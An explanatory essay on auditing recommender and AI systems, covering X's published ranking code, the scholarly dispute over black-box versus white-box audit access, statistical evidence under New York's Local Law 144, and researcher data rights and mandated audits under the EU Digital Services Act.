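- How much does a paid blue checkmark help a post? In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying authors by four for their followers and by two for other users. Those boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's status and may reward it.
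- How do Grok's labels affect what users see? The code can remove posts that Grok labels as spam, but it does not define spam.
- Which reactions does X reward?

The code neither confirms nor contradicts the outside audits, and it cannot explain the tilt to the right that they found. When Grok's labelling is switched on, it marks each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and the published parts are consistent with that. But the tilt could also come from the ranking model, from the choice of posts to rank, or from the checkmark if one side's supporters pay for it more often.

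Auditors can also misread published code. X's release contains old components that read 36 settings which no longer exist. An auditor who didn't check whether the current system uses these components could report a mechanism that X had abandoned. An auditor could also miss a mechanism that X does use, because outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate release, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

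Some of the evidence from inside a company would also come from black-box tests. X could measure the effect of its paid checkmark by scoring the same posts with and without it, just as an outsider submits the same résumé under two names. Outsiders could attempt something similar by buying the checkmark for a randomly chosen half of their accounts and comparing how many people see matched posts from each half. Their results would also include readers' reactions to the checkmark, which the internal test would leave out.

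### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and want auditors of important systems to have two further kinds. *White-box access* lets an auditor inspect a model's internal workings and retrain it. *Outside-the-box access* provides information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as code, training data and internal test results. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally and writes the blog mathbabe, rejected their five main criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, but think some questions require more.

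Part of the disagreement comes from the term itself:

| | What the auditor studies | How the auditor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Answers to inputs that the auditor designs | Queries, often with the developer's permission |
| O'Neil | Records of how a system treated real people | The company supplies them, or a regulator demands them |
| Cen and Alur | The finished model's answers to inputs that the auditor chooses | Queries, possibly before release |

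Casper and colleagues object that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones will reveal a fault. O'Neil replies that auditors with complete historical records do not have to guess. That is a good answer for a lender's credit scores, since past applicants resemble future ones, but a poor one for a chatbot that someone may attack with a new prompt. Most outsiders also lack such records. O'Neil's audits rely on cooperation or legal force, which few audits of search engines and social networks had.

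Casper and colleagues also disagree with O'Neil about whether an auditor should care how a system reaches its decisions. They warn that a system can pass tests for discrimination and still have a flaw in its reasoning. O'Neil considers this unimportant if the system passes consistently. Suppose a hiring program penalises career breaks, and last year's male and female applicants had equally many. The program would pass an audit of last year's records, but would disadvantage women if more of them applied after parental leave this year. Repeated audits would reveal the problem only after it had affected people. An auditor who could read the program might notice the penalty beforehand. An auditor with ordinary query access might also notice it by submitting résumés with and without a break, which is why Cen and Alur value queries over records.

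On other points they mostly agree about the facts. Black-box tests cannot isolate a faulty component or show how to repair it. O'Neil regards both tasks as an engineer's job, and sees a conflict of interest if the auditor is also paid to fix the faults. This division of labour works when the law prohibits an outcome, but less well when the law regulates design, as the Digital Services Act does by requiring large platforms to reduce risks from their recommender systems.

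White-box access clearly helps auditors search for rare failures. An auditor who can see how each part of the input affects a model's calculations can work out which change is most likely to make it fail, instead of trying changes at random. Retraining can reveal dangerous abilities that the developer has suppressed. White-box access is less certain to help when the auditor wants to prove that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's internal state reveals that a user is conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, the model can hardly tailor its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model will usually register what users say about themselves, and finding that information inside the model would not show that the model uses it to flatter them.

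Cen and Alur point out that training data, training methods and a model's general structure are each compatible with many different finished models, and only the finished model shows what the system does. The audit of X's code supports this argument. But Cen and Alur go too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, because an operator can manipulate the answers it gives an auditor. Companies also have an interest in this debate. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

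### Audits as legal evidence

How much access an auditor needs also depends on what the law requires someone to prove. Cen and Alur illustrate this with New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. The law requires employers that screen applicants with software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, normally using records of real applicants. The city's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but don't specify what the auditor should presume.

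Suppose a program selects 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women. If the employer hands over records of 500 men and 500 women, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (Z = 4.0). With records of only 50 men and 50 women, the same gap is not significant (Z = 1.3). If the auditor presumes that the employer complies, the employer benefits from releasing as little data as possible.

A presumption of noncompliance instead gives the employer a reason to release more data. Suppose an employer has to prove that the gap is smaller than 10 percentage points, and the program selects 34 percent of both sexes. With 50 records per sex, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the employer fails despite the equal rates. With 500 per sex, the margin is about 6 points and the employer succeeds. Cen and Alur also note that a statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. Under a presumption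 of compliance, a fair employer could therefore never obtain a significant result in its favor, however much data it released.

A court applying a law about unequal outcomes may need only selection rates as evidence. Much of American law also considers intent, which outputs alone cannot establish. A platform's liability can depend on the cause of an outcome too. Bekavac and Mayer explain that American and European law largely protect platforms from liability for what users post, but not for their own design decisions. An outside audit that finds harmful posts in a feed does not show whether the users or the platform's design is responsible. Evidence that a boost for paying accounts put the posts there would suggest that the design was.

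### What the law lets outsiders do

Operators' terms of service often forbid false accounts and automated data collection, which rules out most sock-puppet audits and much scraping. In the United States, researchers feared that breaking these terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig's team described this risk in 2014, and he and other researchers later sued the government. Some of them wanted to test job sites for discrimination by using invented applicants and employers.

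In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling made audits that use false accounts safer, but it came from a single trial court and does not bind other courts. Operators can also still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Auditors can reduce these risks by designing studies that don't need false accounts. Gauthier and colleagues did this by having participants change a setting in their own accounts.

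The European Union has gone further and given researchers a right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can obtain data already public on the platform. Since October 2025, those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they need it to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to minors. The Act neither mentions nor excludes source code, so it is unclear whether a researcher could demand the missing parts of X's system.

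The European Commission has enforced these rules at least once. In December 2025, it fined X 120 million euros for denying researchers access to data, maintaining an inadequate advertising archive and using a deceptive design for the blue checkmark. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts. A right to data doesn't guarantee good data, as the unreported changes at Facebook show. Researchers who use this right should also ask for a dated record of changes to the algorithm.

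### The first mandated audits

The Act also requires large platforms to pay for independent yearly audits, and these auditors can see much more than outsiders. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares how the first round of audits dealt with the rules on recommender systems. Platforms must explain the main parameters of these systems in "plain and intelligible language" and let users choose between any options they offer. The Act defines few of these terms, so platforms helped to set the standard they had to meet. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook, noted that the company had to supplement many obligations with its own definitions or legal judgement.

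The auditors also used very different methods to check whether users' choices affected their recommendations:

| Platform | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Read the description of the system and looked at sample changes |
| Pinterest | Examined documentation and code |
| Snap | Checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of its systems under its own policies |
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
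| X | Planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |

Chapman considers YouTube's audit the most robust because the auditor examined what the system recommended. It was also the closest to a black-box test. An outsider could repeat it on all five platforms by training a set of accounts identically, switching off personalisation on half of them, and comparing the two groups' feeds. Comparing one account before and after the switch gives weaker evidence, because the recommendations might have changed anyway.
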